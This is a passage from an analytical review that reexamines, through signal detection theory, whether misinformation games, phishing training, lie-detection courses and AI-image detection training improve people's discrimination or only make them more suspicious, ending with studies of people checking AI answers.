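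In the Victoria data, ratings fell more for tweets that people had first rated as true (5 or higher) than for those they had rated 4, and this held when the researchers counted only ratings of 6 or 7. So the game made people doubt true tweets that they had been fairly sure of, and did not mainly affect the ones they were unsure about.

This counts against the ambiguity argument, but not decisively. As Graham and colleagues point out, a high rating has more room to fall. People who give an extreme rating the first time also tend to give a more moderate one the second time, whatever happens in between. And a tweet that somebody rates 6 on a hunch is different from a topic like Brexit, which they have read about many times.

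### An exception from India

Iyengar and colleagues reported the most impressive gain from *Bad News*. They tested 1,002 adults recruited through Indian universities, and a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham put the improvement in AUC at 0.45 standard deviations. The study had no control group, and all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the gain may have come from the second set being easier.

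Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the study with 150 people of Indian nationality, using the same headlines but showing half of the participants the two sets in the opposite order. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. With 150 people, this result is compatible with a true gain of up to about 0.12 standard deviations, but not with one of 0.45. Response bias didn't change significantly either.

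The 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve. If easier headlines had produced the original gain, this group should have improved too, whether or not the game taught them anything. A gain of 0.45 would very probably have shown up even in a group that small. Seabrooke and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a large gain, but they haven't explained where the original gain came from. Their participants came from an online panel rather than universities, the headlines were older, and the designers update the game from time to time, any of which could have affected the result.

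Both experiments used only two true and six fake headlines in each test, which Seabrooke and colleagues call a major limitation. They suggest that the varied results across studies of *Bad News* may come from using so few items.

Seabrooke and colleagues also dismiss a gain among 516 Swedish school students as negligible, which is probably too harsh. Axelsson and colleagues (2024) found that the students' AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after *Bad News*, and Seabrooke and colleagues give the effect size as 0.06 standard deviations. That figure can't be right, because an AUC lies between 0 and 1, so a group that averages 0.87 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.34. A rise of 0.04 must therefore be at least about 0.1 standard deviations. With the usual standard deviation of 0.19, it would be about 0.2, which is similar to the gain in the large study by Roozenbeek and van der Linden. Neither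 study had a control group, so the students' gain may not be due to the game.

### Two larger analyses with opposite answers

Researchers who support inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and short videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

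They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each experiment's effect and the average effect together, and pulls the noisiest estimates towards the average. This suits studies where each person rates only a few headlines.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, combines individual data from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. ("Prebunking" means preparing people for misinformation before they meet it.) It uses network meta-analysis, which can compare interventions that no experiment has tested side by side through the control groups they share. In this analysis, inoculation and media literacy training didn't improve sensitivity but led people to call more information false, as did asking people to write letters to elders.

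Paying people was the only thing that improved their sensitivity without changing their bias. This suggests that some people can tell true news from false better than they usually bother to, and that a test after a course may partly measure effort.

In an earlier meta-analysis, Lu and colleagues (2023) also found that inoculation improves discernment. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis covered other kinds of inoculation besides games. For the studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also reanalysed, Lu and colleagues appeared to find that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news, which fits a general increase in suspicion.

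### Why the analyses disagree

| | Data | Better at telling true from false? | More inclined to call things false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games, 17,867 people | Not significantly more than controls | Yes |
| Graham and colleagues | New data on one game, 353 people | No | Yes |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | New data on one game, 150 people | No | Not significantly |
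| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos, 37,025 people | Yes | No |
| Network meta-analysis | 30 experiments on many interventions, 30,530 people | Not from inoculation or media literacy | Yes, from both |

The disagreement about sensitivity may be smaller than it looks. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham couldn't rule out a modest gain, and a larger analysis with a suitable model could detect one. A gain of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations would fit most of the figures in both analyses. The network meta-analysis is weaker evidence about inoculation than its total of 30,530 people suggests. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, compared with 5,015 who had received media literacy training. An extended analysis included 2,711 who had received inoculation, plus 1,466 who had received inoculation with feedback.

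The network meta-analysis also turned rating scales into categories to calculate d' and the criterion. Where a scale had a midpoint, it treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded the people who gave them, which removed 27.68% of participants. People who choose the midpoint are unsure, and a game may well affect them differently. A single d' can also hide a gain if fake headlines vary more than true ones.

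The disagreement about bias is harder to explain. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear shift towards calling items false, and so did Graham and colleagues with new data. Simchon and colleagues found no shift in a much larger sample. The videos can't fully explain the difference, because Simchon and colleagues also found no shift for games.

The choice of headlines may affect the results. Both Simchon and colleagues and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham worked with experiments by the research group that developed *Bad News*. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford praises Simchon and colleagues for their open data, open code and preregistration, but worries that all 33 experiments might share a flaw. If their fake items carry clearer signs of manipulation than the fake news people usually meet, people could learn to spot those items without getting much better at judging news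 outside the experiments. Stafford knows of no such flaw, and the analysis made Stafford somewhat more inclined to think that inoculation works. But if the flaw exists, adding participants wouldn't fix it, because even ratings from 37,025 people would show only how well they judge unrepresentative headlines.

Other data also suggest that the results depend on the headlines used. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham mention a separate experiment in which their team tested people on a larger set of true and fake news that had actually appeared online, and found no effect of *Bad News* on sensitivity or bias. Stafford cites Hoes and colleagues (2024), who independently collected new data and found more scepticism without better discrimination.

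The choice of comparison also matters, because several of the largest studies of *Bad News*, including the one with 13,564 people, had no control group. In those studies, the measured effect of the game includes any change from rating headlines a second time. Graham and colleagues found that even their control group, who played Tetris, became slightly more suspicious on the second test. Comparing trained people with a control group removes this retest effect. Retesting can't fully explain the disagreement between the reanalyses, however, because the difference of 0.41 in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's figures already takes the controls into account.

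Evidence that bias didn't change also needs a close look at the intervals. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that one type of inoculation made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. The researchers concluded that it had no meaningful effect on how people judged true statements. But the 90% intervals for the two kinds of true statement ran from −0.16 to 0.07 and from −0.19 to 0.01, so a loss on true statements as large as the gain on false ones is still possible.

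### Adding feedback on true headlines

Differences between versions of the training may explain some of the disagreement. *Bad News* teaches people about fake news and very little about true news, and Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that this is one reason it doesn't help people tell the two apart. They also point out that the game teaches explicit rules, whereas people seem to judge headlines largely by feel. In an experiment by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2024), participants did better than chance even though they said they were guessing or using intuition for most headlines.

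Leder and colleagues (2024) added exercises with feedback to *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, to discourage players from becoming too sceptical. Players who got the feedback were better at telling true from false than those who only played, mainly because they judged real news more accurately.

Seabrooke and colleagues list the signal detection results for three of these experiments. The figures are changes from pretest to posttest, in standard deviations. A positive change in bias again means that people called more headlines false.

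| | People | Change in AUC | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4, game only | 2,558 in both groups | −0.05 (p = 0.121) | 0.35 (p < 0.001) |
| Experiment 4, game and feedback | | 0.06 (p = 0.037) | 0.16 (p < 0.001) |
| Experiment 5 | 419 | 0.06 (p = 0.134) | 0.00 (p = 0.975) |
| Experiment 6 | 882 | 0.19 (p < 0.001) | −0.10 (p = 0.004) |

Experiment 4 is especially useful because both groups played the game and only one received feedback. Those who only played became more suspicious and no better at telling true from false, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had found. The experimenters included van der Linden and Roozenbeek, who developed the game, so critics' choices of headlines or methods can't explain the result. Feedback cut the increase in suspicion by more than half and came with a very small gain in sensitivity. In Experiment 6 the gain in sensitivity was larger and people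 became slightly less inclined to call headlines false, but Experiments 5 and 6 had no control group.

A set of experiments that mixed plain games with versions like these could easily show a gain in sensitivity and little average change in bias, even if the plain game alone mainly made people suspicious. Whether this explains Simchon and colleagues' result depends on how the two kinds of training compare within their 33 experiments.

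According to *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments*, interventions have more room to raise people's belief in true news than to reduce their belief in false news, so there is probably more to gain in general from work on true headlines. A game that only warns people about fakes addresses the smaller problem, and it makes the larger one worse if it also leads players to distrust true headlines.

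## Training to spot phishing and lies

A phishing email pretends to come from a bank, an employer or another trusted sender, and tries to get the reader to click a link or type a password into a fake website. Many employers train staff to spot these emails. Researchers were asking whether this training only made people nervous more than ten years before the first studies of *Bad News*.

Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007), in *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, gave 40 people questions from existing "phishing IQ tests", which ask whether a web page is genuine. The researchers varied the share of phishing pages from 25% to 100%, and found no correlation between the number of pages people called phishing and the number that really were. Everybody then went through existing educational material and took a second test with new questions. People flagged a substantially larger share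 of pages than before, but the number they flagged was still unrelated to the number of phishing pages. The researchers concluded that the material had increased people's concern, not their ability.

The first half of that conclusion is safer than the second. People with a d' of 1 and no bias would flag about 40% of the pages when a quarter are phishing and 69% when all of them are, so a complete lack of correlation between the number of phishing pages and the number flagged suggests low sensitivity. But someone who assumes that about half the pages on any test are fake may flag the half that look most suspicious. They would then flag the same number of pages whatever the mix, even if they ranked the pages well. To find out how well people can tell phishing pages from real ones, researchers need to know which pages they flagged.

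### Anti-Phishing Phil

A group at Carnegie Mellon University did keep track of that when it tested *Anti-Phishing Phil*, an online game. *PhishGuru*, a doctoral thesis (Kumaraguru, 2009), describes the game and the experiments. Phil is a young fish who has to eat real worms and avoid bait. Each two-minute round has eight worms, each with a web address, and four of the addresses are genuine and four are phishing. Phil loses one of his three lives if he eats bait, but only ten seconds if he rejects a real worm.

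That scoring should push players towards rejecting worms, but other rules counteract it. Players must judge at least six of the eight addresses correctly to reach the next round, and somebody who rejects everything gets only four. After each round, players see all the addresses again with tips on how to identify each one, so they learn what they missed and why.

In the laboratory study, people with little technical knowledge judged ten websites, half of them phishing, then trained for 15 minutes and judged ten more. The researchers randomly assigned 28 people to play the game or read a printed tutorial with the same advice. They compared both groups with 14 people from an earlier study who had read existing online training materials.

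The share of phishing sites that people missed fell significantly in all three groups, with no significant difference between the groups. False alarms fell significantly only in the group that played the game, which also had significantly fewer afterwards than the group that read existing materials.

Kumaraguru gives d' and c for two of the groups. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from these values using z(F) = −d'/2 − c. They are approximate, because miss rates calculated the same way differ from the reported ones by up to three percentage points.

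| 14 people in each group | Misses | d' | c | False alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing materials | 38% to 12% | 0.81 to 1.43 | 0.03 to −0.51 | 33% to 42% |
| Tutorial | 43% to 19% | – | – | – |
| Game | 34% to 17% | 0.93 to 2.02 | 0.06 to 0.06 | 30% to 14% |

(Kumaraguru says at one point that more caution means a higher c, but in these figures it means a lower one.)

Readers of the existing materials had the largest fall in missed phishing sites, but they also called more genuine sites fake, whereas the players' false alarms roughly halved. An evaluator who counted only misses would choose the existing materials, although Kumaraguru concludes that they make people more alert without teaching them to tell phishing sites from genuine ones.

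This conclusion goes too far. The readers' d' rose by 0.62, more than half the gain from the game. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but with 14 people judging ten sites each, only a very large one would have been. The readers' final d' and c imply that they caught 89% of the phishing sites and wrongly flagged about 42% of the genuine ones. If their d' had stayed at 0.81, catching that many phishing sites would have meant wrongly flagging about 66% of the genuine ones. They probably learned something and also became more willing to flag sites. The comparison between them and the players is also weaker than the one between the players and the tutorial group, because the readers came from a separate study.

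### The same game with more people

The researchers then put the game online and recruited people through mailing lists, with a raffle as an incentive. People in the game group judged six websites before playing, six straight afterwards and six a week later. Each set had three phishing sites and three genuine ones. The main analysis covers the 674 people who took all three tests.

| | Before | Straight after | A week later |
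|---|---|---|---|
| d' | 1.49 | 2.46 | 2.47 |
| c | −0.35 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Phishing sites flagged (calculated) | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Genuine sites flagged (calculated) | 35% | 11% | 11% |

Participants flagged phishing sites at nearly the same rate throughout, so counting only the phishing sites they caught would have made the game look almost useless. The game improved their judgments of genuine sites, which they had been too quick to suspect at first, perhaps because they knew they were taking a phishing test.

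Kumaraguru also sorted the players by their first score. The "novices", who got at most two of the six sites right, initially flagged 43% of the phishing sites and 84% of the genuine ones, much worse than guessing (d' = −1.17). After playing, they flagged 78% of the phishing sites and 22% of the genuine ones (d' = 1.54). The "experts", who started with five or six right, stayed at a d' of about 3.

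The novices' gain is exaggerated because they were picked for their low scores. Someone who guesses on six questions will sometimes get two or fewer right, and will usually do better next time without any training. The whole group's gain doesn't have this problem. A control group judged 12 websites before playing, and Kumaraguru reports no significant change in its results, though the figures given are decision times (18.5 and 18.6 seconds). Players' decision times fell from 21.2 to 11.2 seconds, so they didn't improve by being slower and more careful.

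The one-week result applies mainly to people who had done well. Players who returned for that test had scored 89.1% right after the game, compared with 83.8% for those who didn't return.

### Genuine emails

The Carnegie Mellon group also built *PhishGuru*, which sends people simulated phishing emails and shows anyone who clicks on the link a short comic strip about how to avoid such attacks. This approach, called embedded training, is now common in large organisations. Kumaraguru tested PhishGuru in the laboratory and in field studies at a Portuguese company and at Carnegie Mellon, and reports that people still remembered the lessons after 28 days and were no less willing to click on links in legitimate messages. If the comic strip had only made people wary of email, clicks on legitimate links should have fallen too, although the studies could have missed a small fall.

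Testing people on genuine emails can also reveal what they have misunderstood. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* describes an experiment that compared training through conversation with a voice assistant to training through facts and advice. Participants judged 14 phishing emails and 14 legitimate ones, some of which used persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. Training made no significant difference on the legitimate emails, and participants in every group were too suspicious of them. One person mistook a legitimate email for phishing because it came from the mayor's office, and a mayor is an authority. That person had picked up a real feature of many phishing emails and applied it to a genuine one, just as players of *Bad News* may find emotional language in honest news stories.

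### What workplace trials can and can't show

Most workplace exercises count only clicks on simulated phishing emails. If we treat leaving a link alone as flagging the email, the share of people who click is the miss rate, 1 − H. The exercises include no legitimate emails, so they can't measure the false alarm rate. An employee who never clicks a link gets a perfect record, even if they also ignore legitimate invoices, meeting requests and payroll messages.

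The company can't easily recover the missing figure from its email logs. Nobody has recorded which genuine emails employees should have acted on, so an ignored supplier request looks the same as an ignored newsletter. To get the figure, the company would have to send trained and untrained staff genuine messages that call for a click and compare the results.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is a carefully designed field study that still has this gap. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw training, either a static page or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email. In the control group, those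 who clicked saw only an error message.

Across the study's ten phishing emails, the trained groups' click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. This difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails. Under 2% of recipients clicked the link in a fake request to reset an Outlook password, while nearly 31% clicked the one in a fake notice of a change to the vacation policy. If a company had no control group and sent the vacation email before a course and the password email afterwards, it would see a large improvement even if the course taught nothing.

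But a control group can't show whether the 1.7-point difference came from better judgement or more caution. The control group clicked on about 14% of phishing emails. Suppose its members also followed the link in 70 of every 100 genuine emails that called for it. If training had only made people more cautious, trained staff would follow about 67 of those 100 links, according to the usual formulas. That drop would be easy to miss in daily work, but it could add up because most people receive many more genuine emails than phishing ones.

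Some of the findings suggest that caution played a part. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Ho and colleagues doubt that sessions this short teach much beyond awareness that phishing exists and perhaps "increased paranoia". They also describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues (2024), in which staff who received embedded training did no better than staff who only got emails that warned of the consequences of failing again but did not explain how to recognise phishing.

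Other findings are consistent with some learning. People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who had received one but not completed it. There was no such difference for static pages, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence that the interactive exercises taught people something. If conscientious employees were simply more likely to finish, people who finished a static page should also have failed less often. However, an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish, so it may select more strongly for conscientious people.

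Ho and colleagues didn't study whether training changed how employees reported suspicious emails, because employees could report them in several ways. They note that more reporting could also mean more false reports for IT staff to handle. False reports could provide some of the missing data on genuine emails, but they would miss employees who ignore a genuine email without reporting it.

### Two questions about the same email

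In tests like *Anti-Phishing Phil*, people judge whether something is phishing, but workplace exercises record what people do. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that the two measures aren't interchangeable. They gave people a scenario and a set of emails, and had them decide whether each email was phishing or say what they would do with it. In the first of two experiments, everyone did both tasks, in varying order. In the second, each person did only one.

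In a study described in a Carnegie Mellon press release, *Gone phishin'* (2016), people judged 38 emails, half of which were phishing. On average, they correctly identified just over half of the phishing emails but said they would leave about three quarters of the phishing links unclicked. This greater caution about clicking makes sense, since a person who is unsure about an email can avoid the link without accusing the sender of fraud.

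A training study that asked the first question before the course and the second afterwards could therefore report a gain of about 25 points that had nothing to do with the course. The extra caution also leads people to reject more genuine emails. With a d' of 1 on both questions, people who called half of the phishing emails phishing would also call 16% of the genuine ones phishing. People who left three quarters of the phishing links alone would also leave 37% of the genuine links alone, or more if people discriminate less well when they decide what to do.

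In the first experiment, telling some participants what share of the emails were phishing didn't change their performance. People may need to learn the share by answering and finding out whether they were right, as Wismer and Bohil's students mostly did.

Canfield and colleagues also found that people who expected worse consequences from a wrong decision were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, while more confident people were more willing. The remedies they suggest include telling people about the consequences of phishing, which by their own results should mainly affect response bias, and giving people feedback on their own ability, which might reduce overconfidence. In the press release, Canfield says that some participants caught the vast majority of phishing emails only because they were inclined to think everything was phishing. Canfield suspects that embedded training, too,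 often makes people more cautious without making them better at telling phishing from legitimate emails, but thinks the added caution may be the more useful effect. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, later estimated that work on response bias brings a greater net benefit than work on sensitivity.

### Police officers and liars

People are much worse at spotting lies than at spotting phishing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of more than 24,000 people who judged whether someone was lying, usually from a recording. On average, they recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements. With lies as the signal, H is 0.47 and F is 0.39. This gives a d' of 0.20, barely better than guessing, and a c of 0.18, which means people lean towards believing what they hear.

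At this level of sensitivity, becoming more suspicious barely improves accuracy. To catch 60% of lies instead of 47%, a person would have to disbelieve 52% of honest statements instead of 39%. If lies and honest statements were equally common, the person would disbelieve about one more honest statement for each extra lie caught.

In *"He's Guilty!"*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) combined earlier studies using signal detection theory and found that investigators and people with training were more inclined than untrained people to judge that somebody was lying. Police investigators showed the same tendency in a second study, where those with more experience and training were more biased towards seeing deceit but no more accurate. This correlation doesn't prove that training caused the bias, since suspicious officers may seek out more courses or stay in the job longer. The bias matters because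 an investigator who decides that a suspect is lying may move from asking questions to pressing for a confession, and some of those suspects are innocent.

A course on spotting lies normally teaches the signs of lying, so trainees learn what should make them disbelieve a statement but not what should make them believe it. Masip and colleagues (2009) raised this problem in a paper on the biasing effects of training, which they called *Training to Detect What?*

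The best evidence on lie-detection training comes from a meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues (2016), *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* It covers 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group, 11 of which allowed separate results for lies and truths. The effects are in standard deviations.

| | Studies | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 30 | 0.33 |
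| Accuracy on lies | 11 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy on truths | 11 | 0.06 (not significant) |

Training helped people recognise lies but made no clear difference to how well they recognised true statements. When the training taught cues to truthfulness instead, only their accuracy on true statements improved.

A simple shift towards disbelief, the bias that Meissner and Kassin found, would have made people worse on true statements by about as much as it made them better on lies. That didn't happen on average. The pattern resembles Reviewer B's, with higher sensitivity and a lower c. Extra suspicion alone also can't explain the gain in overall accuracy, if the tests were roughly balanced. Where d' is as low as 0.20 and a test has equal numbers of lies and truths, moving the cut-off from its usual place to the midpoint raises the share of correct answers by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

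The averages may still hide courses that only made people suspicious. If those courses lowered accuracy on truths, while others improved judgement and raised accuracy on both lies and truths, the combined effect on truths could also be near zero. Hauch and colleagues found larger gains when training concentrated on the content of what people said, and only small ones when it taught people to watch for nonverbal signs or just gave them feedback. That may be part of the reason Meissner and Kassin's investigators did so badly, since police interrogation manuals have traditionally taught officers to look for signs of nervousness, which innocent suspects often show too.

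## Training people to judge AI-made images and AI answers

Most courses on spotting AI-made images teach people to look for artefacts, flaws image generators leave behind, such as waxy skin or a misshapen hand. Like lie-detection courses that teach the signs of lying, they give trainees reasons to call an image fake but few reasons to call one real. Matthew Groh of Northwestern University, who has taught such a course to intelligence analysts, explains in Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) that one artefact can be enough to show an image is fake, but the only evidence that a photograph is real is the absence of artefacts.

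Several trials found that after training, people got better at judging fakes and worse at judging real pictures. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), Rehman and colleagues randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or a control group. The trained group was 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the controls, having improved on AI-made faces but got worse on real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial by Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), in which training raised accuracy on AI-made faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real faces by 5.

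A total score alone can't show this trade-off, though it sometimes limits how much of a gain could come from extra flagging. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, gave 268 people 32 photos, half of them edited by hand with tools like Photoshop. People who got feedback on their answers classified 22 photos correctly on average, against 18 in the control group. A group needs a d' of at least 1 to score 22. If the controls had been that sensitive, they would have scored as low as 18 only by giving the same answer to more than nine photos in ten. So the feedback probably improved sensitivity.

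### A half-hour course for intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government analysts. Each judged 40 images as real or AI-made, attended a 30-minute online talk, and then judged 40 more, which gave 2,544 usable judgments. The AI images came from 2024 versions of generators such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and every real photo had an AI counterpart with the same kind of subject.

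The talk showed 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, a mix that could easily bias people toward answering "AI". But the real photos had ordinary flaws, such as compression damage and poor focus, to teach analysts that an oddity doesn't prove an image is AI-made.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose 9 points from 72%, mainly because accuracy on real photos rose 14.2 points. Accuracy on AI images rose only 4 points, which wasn't significant. That would be the opposite of the usual result. False alarms would have fallen a lot while hits barely changed, so sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) would both have risen, and the analysts would have flagged fewer images overall.

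However, the 14.2 points aren't the effect of the training. The researchers split the images into sets A and B. Half the analysts judged A before the talk and B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The table gives the share of correct answers for each set, calculated from the researchers' published regression. Rounding may put a figure off by about a point.

| | Real photos, before | Real photos, after | AI images, before | AI images, after |
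|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 67% | 71% | 78% | 87% |
| Set B | 61% | 63% | 77% | 84% |

On the same real photos, analysts who had heard the talk scored 4 points higher in set A and 2 points higher in set B. The larger figure, 14 points, is the difference between the two groups' changes. Accuracy on real photos rose 10 points, from 61% to 71%, among analysts who started with set B, and fell 4 points, from 67% to 63%, among those who started with set A. Kamali and colleagues treat the difference as the effect of training. But both groups heard the talk, so subtracting one change from the other cancels its effect and leaves only the difference in difficulty between the sets. For portraits, the same calculation gives a gain of 39.8 points on a starting accuracy of 69.3%, which would put accuracy after training at 109%.

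Averaged over the two sets, the hit rate rose from about 78% to 86%, and the false alarm rate fell from about 36% to 33%. Overall accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points. At these rates, d' rose from 1.11 to 1.50 and c fell from −0.20 to −0.31. In the researchers' own signal detection analysis, which also averages over both orders, d' similarly rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) and c fell by 0.12 (p = 0.23). If the false alarm rate had really fallen by 14 points, c would have risen.

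The talk seems to have helped, much as training helped Reviewer B. Analysts caught more AI images without wrongly flagging more real ones, which is better than the usual result. With so few analysts, though, c could have fallen by up to about 0.3. Every analyst heard the talk, so some or all of the improvement may have come from taking a second test.

The analysts' written comments suggest that they had learned to look for specific clues. Before the talk, they tended to name a body part or say that something looked off. Afterwards, they pointed out details such as a door that opened onto empty space or dirt that was too uniform. The share of comments that named a concrete clue rose from 33% to 42%, though analysts wrote less than half as many comments after the talk.

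### Five minutes of practice on AI faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute course in experiments with 664 people, including 283 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The course pointed out flaws in six AI faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, gave ten practice faces with feedback, and showed the flaws again. The faces came from StyleGAN3, a generator released in 2021. The researchers recruited new people for the trained groups rather than assigning participants at random.

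In the first experiment, people saw one face at a time and called it "real" or "not real". The false alarm rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the average d' and c. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* gives 46% and 39% for the two untrained groups.

| | AI faces flagged | Real faces flagged (calculated) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
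| Typical people, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Typical people, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

An evaluator who counted only the AI faces that people caught would find similar gains for typical people (20 points) and super-recognisers (23 points). But after training, typical people still did no better than chance, while super-recognisers did clearly better.

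Part of typical people's gain came from flagging more faces as AI. If their d' had stayed at −0.49 and only c had changed, they would have caught about 13 percentage points more of the AI faces and wrongly flagged about 14 points more of the real ones. They actually caught 20 points more of the AI faces and wrongly flagged about 5 points more of the real ones. Trained people also took about twice as long over each face, so some of the gain may have come from taking more care.

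Gray and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people's willingness to flag faces as AI couldn't affect their scores. People saw a real face and an AI face side by side and picked the one they thought was AI. Trained typical people were right 48% of the time, against 42% without training, and trained super-recognisers 64%, against 54%. In d', these gains are about half as large as those in the first experiment (0.23 and 0.39, against 0.42 and 0.71), though the two experiments used different people, which may explain some of the gap. The effect of training was still significant (p < 0.001).

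### Training overall impressions

The untrained typical people, whose d' was −0.49, were noticing a real difference between the faces but interpreting it backwards. If they had reversed every answer, their d' would have been 0.49.

According to AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and people often take these qualities as signs of a human. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) built a course on this, described in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. The course drew attention to six qualities of the whole face (symmetry, proportionality, attractiveness, distinctiveness, memorability and expressiveness) and ignored artefacts. All 45 participants improved on faces they hadn't trained on, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. In a control study, retesting alone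 didn't explain the gain, and a Canadian team repeated the result online.

Whether response bias could explain the gain depends on how accuracy was measured. If accuracy counts real and AI faces equally, flagging more faces as AI can't explain how some people became nearly perfect, because someone who flags every face gets only half right. If accuracy means the share of AI faces caught, extra flagging could explain part of the gain. Including very symmetrical and attractive real people among the test faces would be a good check, since a trainee who has only learned to distrust good looks would flag them.

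These results may also go out of date quickly. Dawel and colleagues used StyleGAN faces too, and Dawel says they still need to find out whether the training works on other generators. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) says visible errors have become far less common as generators have improved. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls AI detection a "moving target" because viewers also learn new cues and change their expectations.

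Two earlier experiments on morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces, suggest that artefact training helps less once the obvious artefacts are gone. Robertson and colleagues (2018) left in flaws such as blurred hair and jawlines, and found that training people to look for them helped. Kramer and colleagues (2019) removed those flaws, taught subtler signs such as smooth skin, and found no effect. A trainee who keeps looking for flaws that new generators don't produce will miss more fakes. Real photographs will still have compression damage and odd lighting, so the trainee may well keep raising false alarms.

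### How well untrained people check AI answers

It is hard to find comparable trials of training for people who check AI-written text, code or the work of AI agents. Some studies report both kinds of mistake by untrained people, which provides a baseline for any future course.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested experts checking an AI system that grades teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

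If we count a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the 80 correct scores. This gives a d' of 1.13 and a c of 0.72, so they could tell correct scores from wrong ones fairly well but were reluctant to flag them. With the same d' and no bias, they would have caught 71% of the errors and wrongly flagged 29% of the correct scores. A course that only made them more willing to flag scores could therefore raise the catch rate by 27 points without improving their judgment of teaching videos.

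The 44% probably overstates how well they would do in real work, because Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone. When the 12 experts first scored a biology video, they all missed an error that had not been planted, accepting as essentially correct an explanation that put DNA copying in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. The AI pointed out this error.

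In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged 15 ChatGPT answers to reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could spot the mismatch. For medium-length answers, participants rejected 54% of the wrong ones and 19% of the correct ones, a d' of about 1. For short answers, they rejected 25% of the wrong ones and 29% of the correct ones, which is no better than guessing. Long answers fell in between. With only seven wrong answers across three lengths, the differences may come from the particular questions.

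### When practice with an AI tool moves the cut-off

Practising with an AI tool can also change how much evidence people want. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people looked for a theme in sets of words, and those who saw an AI recommendation said "present" more readily than those who worked alone. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their c significantly between the practice round and the test. People who could use the AI to explore the evidence but saw no recommendation did not lower theirs significantly. They took longer over each decision, averaging 48.5 seconds against 28.9 for those who saw a recommendation without an explanation.

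In Benk and Miller's analysis, people started out very reluctant to say "present" (baseline c = 1.16). The largest shift, 0.34, therefore left them less biased than before, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias".

They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d' but no different c. This is weak evidence because the participants were members of the public recruited online, not professional analysts, and similar average cut-offs don't show that the recommendations moved everyone's cut-off by the same amount.

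### AI models as reviewers

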